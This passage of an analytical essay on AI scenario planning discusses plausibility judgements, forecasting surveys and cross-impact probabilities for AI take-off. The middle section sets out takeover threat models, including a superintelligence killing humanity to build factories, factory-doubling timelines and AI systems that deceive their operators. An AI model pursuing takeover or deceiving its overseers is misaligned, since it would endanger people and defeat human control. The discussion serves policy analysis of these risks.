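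An outcome can fit people's prior knowledge even if they have never seen it happen, because they may understand how its parts are connected. Connell and Keane compare two imaginary flightless creatures. One is small, has wings and nests in trees, while the other has large wings and nests on the ground. The tree-nester has more of the features of a typical bird, but the ground-nester seems the more plausible bird because people know that flightlessness and nesting on the ground go together. The familiarity critique is therefore strongest when a judge has rejected an unfamiliar outcome without looking at the causes that would produce it.

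A good story can also make a future seem more plausible than it should. In rating experiments such as those in Connell and Keane's *What plausibly affects plausibility?*, people found a pair of events more plausible when one seemed to cause the other than when one merely followed the other. When another team reordered a story's sentences so that readers had trouble connecting causes with effects, the story seemed less plausible to them. A skilled writer could use the same effect to make take-off convincing without adding evidence for it.

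Ease of imagination affects probability judgements too. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily examples of it, or ways it could happen, come to mind. They wrote that the plausibility of the scenarios people think of serves as "a clue to the likelihood of the event". If so, a group may think about scenarios in the same way whether a planner asks which are "probable" or which are "plausible".

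The evidence closest to a planning workshop comes from Walton, O'Kane and Ruwhiu's *Developing a Theory of Plausibility in Scenario Building* (2019), which Derbyshire and colleagues cite. Participants in scenario planning judged plausibility by "what has gone on before" and openly used their own past as a frame of reference, so the choice of participants matters. Officials who have spent their careers on pensions policy have mostly seen problems that grow by a few per cent a year. Someone who worked on the coronavirus pandemic in its first weeks has seen a problem double within days, and may find a rapid acceleration in AI easier to accept.

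### Familiar publishers

Most people who use scenarios did not help write them. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!*, asks why such readers take some energy scenarios seriously and discard others. The article proposes a model based on philosophy, psychology, linguistics and narrative theory, but reports no experiment. In the model, readers respond to how a scenario's story is told, how its parts fit together, and how credible they find its source and method. Their own worldview and style of thinking also affect their judgement. Two ministers could therefore read the same account of take-off, with the same evidence, and disagree about whether it is plausible.

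The book *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (Schmidt-Scheele, 2020) tests some of these ideas experimentally and explains how plausibility judgements vary with the method used to build a scenario. If a team presents its slowdown scenario as a table of figures and its take-off scenario as a short story, readers may be comparing the formats as well as the futures.

Evidence from the energy industry suggests that people use familiarity as a short cut. Braunreiter and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo*, studied how executives at Swiss utilities choose scenarios. Universities, companies and campaign groups publish a wide variety, but the executives often focused on a few. Because the models behind the scenarios are complex, they relied partly on whether they knew the publisher and its style of reporting. That is understandable when nobody has time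 to check a model, and a publisher with a good record deserves some trust. But if the familiar publishers all think alike, reading several of their scenarios adds little.

### An experiment with three words

In 2021 Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether the word "plausible" broadens people's thinking. They recruited 264 native English speakers with university degrees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw diagrams of the forces affecting monthly deaths from COVID-19 in England and the median price of a home in the United Kingdom. The diagrams also gave the August 2021 values, 2,989 deaths and £264,244.

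Participants in the experiment gave a high and a low value for deaths six months ahead and for house prices a year ahead. One third gave "probable" values, another third gave "plausible" values, and the rest gave "surprising" ones. Everyone saw a simple diagram for one quantity and a complex diagram for the other. The researchers expected "surprising" to produce the widest range between low and high, followed by "plausible" and then "probable", and they expected complex diagrams to produce wider ranges than simple ones.

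The table gives the average low and high estimates, with the average range in brackets.

| Quantity and diagram | Probable | Plausible | Surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, simple | 1,531 to 6,654 (5,123) | 1,661 to 5,693 (4,032) | 1,138 to 41,095 (39,935) |
| Deaths, complex | 1,453 to 6,625 (5,172) | 1,274 to 12,012 (10,739) | 2,490 to 12,610 (10,120) |
| House price, simple | £232,517 to £298,930 (£66,413) | £215,673 to £315,797 (£100,123) | £191,525 to £365,776 (£174,251) |
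| House price, complex | £230,608 to £315,986 (£85,378) | £227,883 to £310,740 (£82,857) | £190,830 to £403,449 (£212,619) |

Derbyshire and colleagues label the low and high figures as differences from the August 2021 value, but the figures appear to be the estimates themselves. Subtracting the low figure from the high one gives almost exactly the range in every row, whereas differences above and below a starting value would have to be added to give the range. Reading the figures as differences would also produce absurd answers. A fall of £232,517 from £264,244 would mean that people asked for a "probable" low price expected the median home to cost less than £32,000.

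The figures make sense as estimates. With the simple house-price diagram, people asked for probable values gave a range from 12% below the current price to 13% above it. The range widened to 18% below and 20% above for "plausible" values, and to 28% below and 38% above for "surprising" ones.

The wording had a statistically significant effect on the range for both deaths (F = 3.98, p = 0.020) and house prices (F = 21.64, p < 0.001). After allowing for the other factors, it accounted for about 3% of the variation for deaths and 14% for house prices. The complexity of the diagram had no significant effect on either range. The next table compares the words in pairs. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the words had no effect, and d is the size of the difference relative to how much individual answers varied. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5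 medium and 0.8 large.

| Comparison of ranges | Deaths | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising and probable | p = 0.016, d = 0.33 | p < 0.001, d = 0.85 |
| Surprising and plausible | p = 0.030, d = 0.29 | p < 0.001, d = 0.66 |
| Plausible and probable | p = 0.102, d = 0.19 | p = 0.039, d = 0.27 |

Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people understand "plausible" and "probable" in much the same way, but their results make it seem more likely that "plausible" slightly widens the range people consider than that it has no effect. The plausible range for house prices was significantly wider than the probable one, as they had predicted. For deaths the difference was not significant, but it went in the same direction and was nearly as large relative to the variation in answers. Averaged across the two diagrams, the plausible range was about 21% wider for house prices and 43% wider for deaths.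 The researchers had recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could easily miss a small one.

The p-values also come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double them, to about 0.08 for plausible versus probable house prices and 0.06 for surprising versus plausible death tolls. Neither difference would be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

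The case for "surprising" is strong for house prices but much weaker for deaths. With the complex diagram of deaths, the surprising range was slightly narrower than the plausible one. It was wider only with the simple diagram, where the standard deviation of the range was 124,269, about three times the average. Since a range cannot be negative, a spread that large means a few people gave enormous figures that pulled up the average. Most participants may have changed their answers far less than the table suggests.

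The experiment asked participants only for "a plausible high value", and a sensible person might answer with a fairly ordinary one. Planners using intuitive logics ask for extremes at this stage, so their workshops could elicit more extreme values than the experiment did.

The Prolific participants were not experts in epidemics or housing, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a real workshop brings informed people together for several days. Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a realistic version would need several hundred knowledgeable people in comparable teams, which helps explain why researchers have run so few experiments on scenario planning. It is hard to guess which way expertise would change the result, because an expert on AI knows more ways for progress to accelerate but has also spent years getting used to the way it has gone so far.

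The experiment also measured only how wide the ranges were, not whether they contained what happened later or would have helped anyone make a better decision. Someone asked for a surprising number can name a bigger one without believing that it could occur.

After the main task, participants rated how far they agreed with 11 statements about the word they had been given, such as "likely to happen" and "follows from an understandable and compelling story". The researchers then grouped the statements whose answers tended to go together. Statements about likelihood and statements about a coherent story formed a single cluster in the "surprising" group but separate clusters in the "plausible" group, so people who had just used the word "plausible" did distinguish a coherent story from a likely event. This counts against the conclusion that the two words mean the same to people, and is consistent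 with the small difference in their estimates.

### When fit with the past is evidence

Defenders of plausibility can reply that some people use the word carelessly, but that it properly means more than "probable". Urueña's *Understanding “plausibility”* takes this view, and treats plausibility as a methodological criterion that also helps people to anticipate the future. The two ideas also follow different rules, since an official can call both a slowdown and a take-off highly plausible but cannot give each an 80% chance. A facilitator could explain this before the exercise begins, a step the experiment did not include. However, this defence is about what the word ought to mean, so it does not answer the familiarity critique, which is about what people do when they hear it.

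A stronger reply is that people are often right to rely on the past, because knowledge of how things have worked is the main evidence anyone has about how they will work. No scenario could meet the standard of sufficient evidence in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* if fit with existing knowledge did not count. For example, a planner is right to rely on experience when rejecting a scenario in which a data centre runs without electricity.

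The critique therefore applies when a judge uses experience of outcomes in place of experience of causes. No government has ever had only weeks to respond to a new technology, but that past outcome is weak evidence about a technology that might improve itself. It is more useful to know that training a new model takes months and a great deal of computing power, because these requirements are causes that limit how fast a take-off could go. The department can use them to identify what would have to change before the scenario could happen.

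Experience of outcomes still has some value as a starting point. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) lists "crazy things rarely happen" as one general reason for scepticism about AI. A planner can use this to set a low starting probability without ruling the claim out regardless of the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of claims that sound as strange as take-off turn out to be true, and that the department then finds evidence ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 2:98 to 20:98, and the probability from 2% to about 17%.

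### "Science fiction" and supply chains

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed, and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. This claim goes well beyond take-off, since AI could advance very rapidly without killing anyone. People who rejected the scenario in their replies did so in very different ways.

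Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, refers to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" and calls a well-known book on the subject entertaining science fiction, though he also credits it with getting people to take AI risk seriously. The word "absurd" gives a reader little to examine, but the essay also makes a more specific objection. Marcus expects that machines will eventually be superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best humans, but he says he has never seen anyone explain properly how such a machine, even a hostile one, would get from wanting power to killing every human. Someone who believes in the scenario can try to supply that missing step.

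In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball focuses more on where the claim comes from. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long history of stories about intelligent machines, and that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and has little to do with probabilities. This is a fair objection to believing Coxon and Hubinger simply because they work in AI. But the events they fear could still happen, because a company may have selfish reasons to say something true. Similarly, Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel prize gives people a reason to listen to his warnings, but they still need an account of how the danger would arise.

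Kaveh (2026), a physicist who also writes science fiction, makes a more specific argument in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. Kaveh accepts that machines could become more capable than the best humans and could have goals that people do not want, but objects to what happens next in *AI 2027*. In one ending of that detailed scenario, a superintelligent system kills humanity in 2030 to make room for factories and solar panels. Kaveh complains that such stories devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and only a few vague paragraphs to the killing. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the world to build a civilisation of machines would take a long time, and that someone would notice an AI preparing a coordinated global attack. In Kaveh's view, being more capable does not guarantee a win in the physical world the way it does in chess.

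Both sides can test this objection with estimates. Suppose an AI controls one robot factory and needs 1,000, and each factory can build a copy of itself in a year. The number doubles every year, so reaching 1,000 takes about ten years, and a takeover by 2030 is impossible by this route. If a factory can copy itself in a month, reaching 1,000 takes about ten months. The disagreement is then about construction times, mining and transport, on which engineers have evidence.

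One reply to Kaveh's argument is that an AI that wanted to kill people might not need factories first if it could spread an engineered disease, though it would still have to prepare the attack undetected. Another is that some delays in present supply chains come from human practices, such as working hours and planning permission, rather than physics. An argument from mechanism can therefore also rest partly on what is familiar, so a planner should ask which delays a very capable machine could avoid.

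The objection also removes little of the department's own scenario. If Kaveh is right, human extinction by 2030 drops out, but AI could still do most AI research, find weaknesses in government computers and leave officials with weeks to respond, because none of that requires shipping much steel. People who call a scenario "science fiction" tend to reject all of it, while an argument about one step shows which other parts could still happen.

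Dan Williams makes a similar distinction about AI scepticism in general. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, soon surpass humans at nearly every mental task, and transform society very quickly. Each of these claims has a direction as well as a speed and a scale. Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics of the speed and scale. But he thinks a responsible sceptic has to accept how fast AI has improved, and should not deny abilities that AI already has or is clearly about to gain. Nor should they assume that human thought has a mysterious basis that machines could never copy.

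He argues that even the best sceptical arguments show only that change may be slower or more uneven than the enthusiasts expect. None of these arguments is conclusive, so sceptics must accept that the enthusiasts might be right, and he thinks governments should give this possibility serious weight. The department therefore has a reason to keep take-off in its set of scenarios while it debates the date. This is not enough to decide whether to pay for a crash programme, because an acceleration in 2029 would call for very different spending now than one in 2045.

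### Checks to run before dropping a scenario

When someone calls a scenario implausible, the team should ask why and write down the answer. The reason often shows whether that person is reacting to an unfamiliar outcome or has found a problem with its causes.

| Reason for rejecting take-off | What it depends on | How to follow it up |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing like it has ever happened." | Experience of outcomes | Ask which step in the story could not happen |
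| "It sounds like a film." | Resemblance to fiction | Ask for another reason |
| "The companies benefit if we believe it." | The source of the claim | Look for evidence from people with nothing to gain |
| "Automated researchers would run short of computing power." | A cause | Estimate when the shortage would start and how much it would slow progress |

The official's doubt that automated research would speed up progress enough is a reason of the last kind, and some evidence now bears on it. Dan Williams reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. This should make her take her colleagues' view more seriously. But a single near-doubling of the rate of improvement is not a take-off, and she can reasonably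 ask whether the rate will double again.

The team can also replace the word "plausible" in the question. Suppose it needs limits for the number of serious AI incidents the department will face in 2030. Half the members privately write down the highest plausible number, and the other half write down the highest number that would be surprising but possible. The question includes "possible" because anyone can think of a surprising number that could never occur. If the typical answers are 40 and 300, the team should consider the numbers between them, which the usual question would have left out. Someone might explain that a flaw in one widely used AI agent could cause hundreds of incidents in the same week. If no one can explain how the number could reach 300, the team can record that figure and reconsider it when they next revise the scenarios. A few people's answers will vary a lot by chance,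 so it is worth trying this on several quantities before concluding that the change of word made a difference.

The last check is to ask whether the same judge would have rejected a description of 2026's AI in 2021. The description might say that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software in a single year, and help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. All of this has happened, although in 2022 forecasters with strong records gave the gold medal only a 2.3% chance.

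People who know how a prediction turned out will probably remember being more open-minded about it than they were. The team should therefore test the judge's reason for rejecting a scenario instead of the judge's memory. It can collect old predictions about technology, including failed ones such as the expectation that driverless cars would soon replace most drivers, and check which of them the same reason would have applied to. Suppose four of the predictions came true and eight did not. "Nothing like it has ever happened" might apply to all twelve, in which case it does not help to tell true predictions from false ones. "It needs too much construction in the time available" might apply to one of the true predictions (25%) and six of the false ones (75%), so an objection of this kind deserves some weight.

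Twelve predictions are too few to measure a rule's accuracy, and the team's choice of predictions could easily favour one answer. The team should collect the predictions before anyone says which reasons they intend to test.

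## Putting probabilities on scenarios

The official who wants to know how likely take-off is before he spends time on it needs a probability, which a plausibility judgement does not provide. Millett favours assigning probabilities to scenarios. In more than 100 projects, he watched scenario teams and executives settle on the stories they found "most interesting". Probabilities make this harder, because managers who have given an unwelcome scenario a 60% chance will find it awkward to focus on one they like instead.

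Assigning probabilities also exposes people's assumptions. Two officials who both call take-off "a real possibility" may never discover that they disagree. If one says 20% and the other 5%, each has to explain why, and they may find that one expects AI companies to automate their research by 2028 while the other expects a shortage of chips. They can then look for evidence on both points and revise their figures. Millett also wants planners to compare the most likely scenario with the one they most want. If the department hopes for international cooperation on AI and gives it a 50% chance, it can ask which actions would raise that chance.

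Millett's case rests on argument and on his own experience, and he does not compare companies that used probabilities with companies that did not.

### When authors give no numbers

Climate researchers have had the same dispute. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The panel called them equally sound and gave none a probability. It had reason to be cautious. Morgan's *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System* lists causes of uncertainty that grow the further ahead one looks, such as geopolitical conditions, the pace of development in poorer countries and the cost of energy technology.

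Critics replied that users would supply their own probabilities. An engineer designing a sea wall has to choose a height, and any height implies a view of how likely the higher-emissions scenarios are. If the people who know most about the scenarios don't estimate that likelihood, the engineer has to do it with less knowledge. Some users will treat all the scenarios as equally likely, while others will pick the middle one or whichever suits their argument. The critics also objected to detailed storylines, because a vivid story seems likelier than it is and draws attention away from the many futures that nobody wrote up.

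Many researchers who used a later high-emissions scenario, RCP8.5, called it "business as usual", so readers took its results as a forecast. RCP8.5 was designed to represent the upper end of what earlier studies had projected for a world without climate policy, and it assumes roughly a fivefold rise in coal use by 2100. Critics argued that it had become very unlikely as renewable energy got cheaper. Defenders answered that it was still useful for studying severe warming, and that carbon released by thawing soils could partly offset lower human emissions. A scenario that makes a poor forecast can still be a good test, and with even a rough statement of likelihood, readers would have known whether to treat RCP8.5 as a forecast or only as a test.

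Some planners try to avoid assigning probabilities by telling managers to consider all scenarios equally likely. Millett reports that this is standard advice among his opponents, but it still assigns probabilities. With five scenarios, each gets 20%. If the planners then split one scenario into two versions, each of the six gets about 17%, although nothing in the world has changed.

### Three objections and some evidence

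Millett also lists his opponents' objections, and researchers have since found evidence for some of them. One is false precision, since "20%" looks like a measurement even when it is a guess. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. For one question, they estimated the share of contestants that the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. Their ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of them could be right, whatever the result.

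The form of a question can affect the answer even more than the topic does. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites a 2023 survey on human extinction by 2100. Respondents gave a median of 5% when they answered in per cent. The median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given the odds of events such as a lightning strike as examples. The department should therefore ask its own questions in at least two forms. If the answers differ widely, officials have not yet formed a view that a number could express.

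Opponents also fear that managers will plan only for the most likely scenario. Suppose the department gives a slowdown 30%, continued progress 50% and take-off 20%. If it prepares only for continued progress, there is a 50% chance that it will face a different scenario. A director could see this mistake from the probabilities, but one in a hurry may read only the largest. Planners can reduce this risk by listing the likely damage from each scenario beside its probability.

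Disagreement is harder to deal with. Millett's opponents fear that an argument over numbers will undo the team spirit that the exercise was meant to build. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of deliberation. A team that cannot agree on one number can still record several, with the reasons for each. Millett himself would leave the numbers out where a team is not comfortable with Bayesian probability.

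### Making a set add up to one

To assign probabilities to scenarios, people need a complete list of outcomes, which is the requirement Shackle objected to. The outcomes must also exclude one another, so that no future is counted twice, and people must be able to describe them well enough to recognise them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this last requirement the central difficulty with AI, because many of the possible harms have never happened and nobody has thought of them.

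Most published AI scenarios don't meet these conditions. The Government Office for Science built its five from six critical uncertainties and left most of the combinations without a story. Another set came out of a workshop that Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, held in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of AI. The organisers described four versions of 2030:

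- **The Pause Perdures:** society has chosen to keep AI at about the level of GPT-4, the leading model of the time, or slightly above it.
- **Gatekeeper:** an international non-governmental body controls the only superintelligent system and helps to prevent rivals.
- **Accelerando, Diminuendo:** competing companies' systems make more and more of the decisions, and the human population has begun to fall sharply.
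- **Crash on Takeoff:** a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

None of the four stories describes a 2030 in which companies still compete, AI keeps improving and the population is not falling, which was roughly the situation at the end of 2026. If someone gave the four stories probabilities that added up to 100%, this future would have a probability of zero. The organisers asked participants about narrower events instead of giving the stories probabilities.

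A planner can repair such a set by giving probabilities to regions instead of stories. A region contains every future that falls between stated limits. Each story, with all its details, is one example of what might happen inside a region, and is far less likely than the region as a whole.

To do this for AI progress, the department could choose a published index of AI capability and record how much the best score rose in 2026. At the end of 2030, it would compare that rise with the largest rise in any calendar year from 2027 to 2030. The thresholds and probabilities here are invented.

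| Region | Largest yearly rise in 2027–2030, compared with 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Less than half as large | 28.5% |
| Continued progress | At least half as large, but less than three times | 47.5% |
| Take-off | At least three times as large | 19% |
| Other | Nobody can tell, because the index has ended or no longer covers the leading systems | 5% |

The department obtained these figures by reserving 5% for "other" and reducing its earlier 30%, 50% and 20% in proportion. The reserve covers the risk that AI companies might stop letting outsiders test their best systems, possibly because of a take-off inside a company.

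The thresholds are arbitrary, and a year with 2.9 times the progress of 2026 would feel much like one with three times. But with them, two people who disagree about AI could look at the same figures in 2031 and agree which region the world was in, which they couldn't do with the phrase "AI progress takes off".

### Cross-impact analysis

The chance of a whole scenario depends on how its parts affect one another. For example, take-off might make international cooperation less likely, because governments in a race have little time to negotiate. Cross-impact analysis, which Kahn's colleagues devised at RAND, accounts for such effects.

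Suppose the department sets "other" aside for the moment. It gives take-off a probability of 0.2 and cooperation, meaning a signed agreement between the United States and China to limit and inspect the training of the most capable systems, a probability of 0.5. Its experts then estimate that if take-off occurs, the chance of cooperation is only 0.3. Three steps give the probabilities of all four combinations:

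1. Take-off with cooperation has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.
2. The rest of the take-off probability, 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.14, goes to take-off without cooperation.
3. Cooperation has 0.5 in total, so 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44 is left for cooperation without take-off. The last combination gets what remains, 0.36.

| Scenario | With the experts' estimate | If the two were independent | If take-off rises to 0.4 |
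|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off, cooperation | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Take-off, no cooperation | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| No take-off, cooperation | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| No take-off, no cooperation | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Multiplying 0.2 by 0.5 would assume that take-off has no effect on cooperation. It would give take-off without cooperation, perhaps the most dangerous of the four worlds, a probability of 0.10, when the experts' views imply 0.14. To restore the 5% for "other", the planner multiplies every figure by 0.95.

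In the last column, new evidence doubles the chance of take-off but does not change how take-off affects cooperation. The planner therefore keeps the chance of cooperation at 0.3 with take-off and 0.55 without it (0.44 ÷ 0.8). The overall chance of cooperation falls from 0.5 to 0.45, although the planner has learned nothing new about diplomacy.

The method also reveals contradictions. An expert might say that cooperation would make governments complacent, and that take-off would have a 0.5 chance if there were cooperation. The probability of take-off with cooperation would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 for take-off as a whole. One of the three numbers has to change, and discussing which one may be more useful than the final figure.

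Battelle's version handled up to 24 factors, which Millett calls descriptors, each with two to four possible outcomes. Experts gave each outcome a starting probability and filled in a matrix of how every outcome would affect the outcomes of the other factors. The software then moved each probability up to 1 or down to 0 and reported which combinations came up most often. With 24 factors and three outcomes each, the matrix has 72 × 69 = 4,968 cells. Nobody can think carefully about that many judgements, and the software cannot correct careless ones. A small team will probably learn more from four or five factors that it has argued about properly. Millett sees simulation as the main benefit, because planners can force one event to occur and see how the other probabilities change.

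### Slow, moderate or rapid

The largest attempt to put numbers on AI scenarios is a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. The institute recruited more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the early results.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports the probabilities experts gave to slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it outperforms every human software engineer and does years of research in weeks or days. The average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

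The panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, not the probability of each scenario. The pseudonymous writer titotal shows why this matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it does not. Her best estimate of the share is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%, well above the 23% chance she gives the scenario. The institute corrected its report. Its researchers defended the question, arguing that they could use a vote in 2030 to score the forecasters, whereas people might never agree on whether progress had been "rapid".

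Bouchard had also objected that the slow scenario already contained a great deal of progress and that respondents could not choose "none of these". One of the survey's authors replied that anyone who expected less could still pick "slow" as the closest match, and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Under this rule, the three options cover every outcome. But "slow" then includes both a complete standstill and AI that does half of all day-long software jobs, and the department would want different budgets for the two.

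In a later study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public for probabilities directly. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the 69 economists on average gave the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid one 14%, which leaves 39% for slow progress. The AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

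The researchers also asked what would happen to the economy in each scenario, to separate disagreement about how soon very capable AI would arrive from disagreement about what it would do. Economists expected American growth of 2.5% a year up to 2050 overall and 3.5% if progress was rapid. They were much less certain in the rapid case, where their ranges for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy was about what very capable AI would do. Better forecasts of take-off would therefore settle only part of the argument, and the department also needs to ask how much disruption a take-off would cause.

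Conditional questions can show a planner how much a forecast depends on the choice of scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Estimates of small probabilities like these changed by a factor of 750,000 with the form of the question, so the gap between the scenarios deserves more trust than either figure.

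### Forecasting the steps instead of the story

At the 2023 workshop, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute used their four stories to find events worth forecasting. Over two days, about 20 specialists and professional forecasters listed developments that would push the world towards each story, ranked them, and matched the top 20 or so with possible policies. They then forecast how likely each policy was, and how likely the developments were with and without that policy.

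Participants put the chance that AI agents would improve the software around their own language model at 90% without restrictions on how programs can call such models, and at 67% with them. They gave the restrictions only a 7% chance of becoming law by 2027. The overall chance of self-improvement was therefore 0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90%, or about 88%. If a campaign raised the chance of the law from 7% to 27%, the overall chance would fall to about 84%, assuming that the law itself causes the difference between 90% and 67%. But a society that passes such a law may also be more cautious in other ways. If that caution explains part of the difference, the campaign would achieve less.

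Participants gave a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030 an 80% chance. The term meant a disaster, or several within 30 days, that led at least one senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. The organisers chose a threshold that anyone could check, but an official might express concern about an incident that did little damage, so the forecast is less alarming than it sounds. Planners can easily make the same mistake when they define regions for their own scenarios.

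Only five or six people answered the average question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the figures as fully authoritative. The approach has nonetheless spread. Convergence Analysis' *Conference Report* describes an October 2024 event, held with Metaculus, at which 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters assessed the economic effects of three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. Petrini and Erkers wrote two scenarios for the Foresight Institute, a research non-profit, each "plausible given specific conditions". Forecasters could enter a contest by commenting on related Metaculus questions. With such questions, authors can keep a scenario's story and still let readers check whether its early steps come true.

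### Asking underwriters for a price

Insurers routinely put numbers on events that have never happened. In 2024 the American government's terrorism insurance programme had them estimate what they would pay for damaged buildings, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The programme specified the amount of radioactive caesium in the car, the weight of the explosive and the wind direction.

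Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this regularly for AI. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Underwriters, the people at an insurer who judge and price risks, would then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost, and decision-makers would combine the results. The two groups would work independently but repeat the process, so that each could learn from the other's results. Keeping them independent is sensible because people who have spent a long time on a frightening story are poor judges of how likely it is. Over time, the process would identify events that no one had imagined, so that people could prepare for them.

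In the basic model, which comes from insurance, events arrive at random at some average rate and cause losses of varying size. Suppose an underwriter judges that AI-assisted attacks will shut down the tax system once every 50 years on average and cost £3 billion each time. Over five years, the expected number of attacks is 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1 and the expected loss is £300 million. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. If a modest response capacity would halve the damage, it would save an average of £150 million over the five years from this risk alone.

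The Atlanta exercise supports only half of this proposal, because the insurers assumed the attack and estimated only the loss. They also had long experience of what buildings and medical treatment cost. Underwriters have no such experience with AI systems that deceive their operators, and may end up guessing as the department's officials would. Narratives can also overlap. If one describes an attack on the tax system and another an attack on the cloud provider that runs it, a single event could fit both, and adding the two rates would count it twice. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under reasonable assumptions about costs, their process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, but they have not yet shown that underwriters can supply the estimates it needs.

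### How good the numbers have been

Forecasters have been making checkable predictions about AI for long enough to have a track record, and most of their errors have been underestimates of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The table gives some of the comparisons, including two of Todd's own forecasts as a member of the institute's panel.

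| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
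| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues' median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or giving substantial help with one, by 2040, which is 4% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. Their experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less. OpenAI released a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

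Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the best system reached 40.7%. They were fairly close on most of the other tests, but underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Even a few months can be too long to forecast well, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the panel's experts predicted AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

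These misses are related. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. One wrong guess about the trend would produce errors in mathematics, programming and revenue at once, so the table shows one large mistake several times. The next mistake could be in the other direction. For example, Todd's revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on total output and employment by now.

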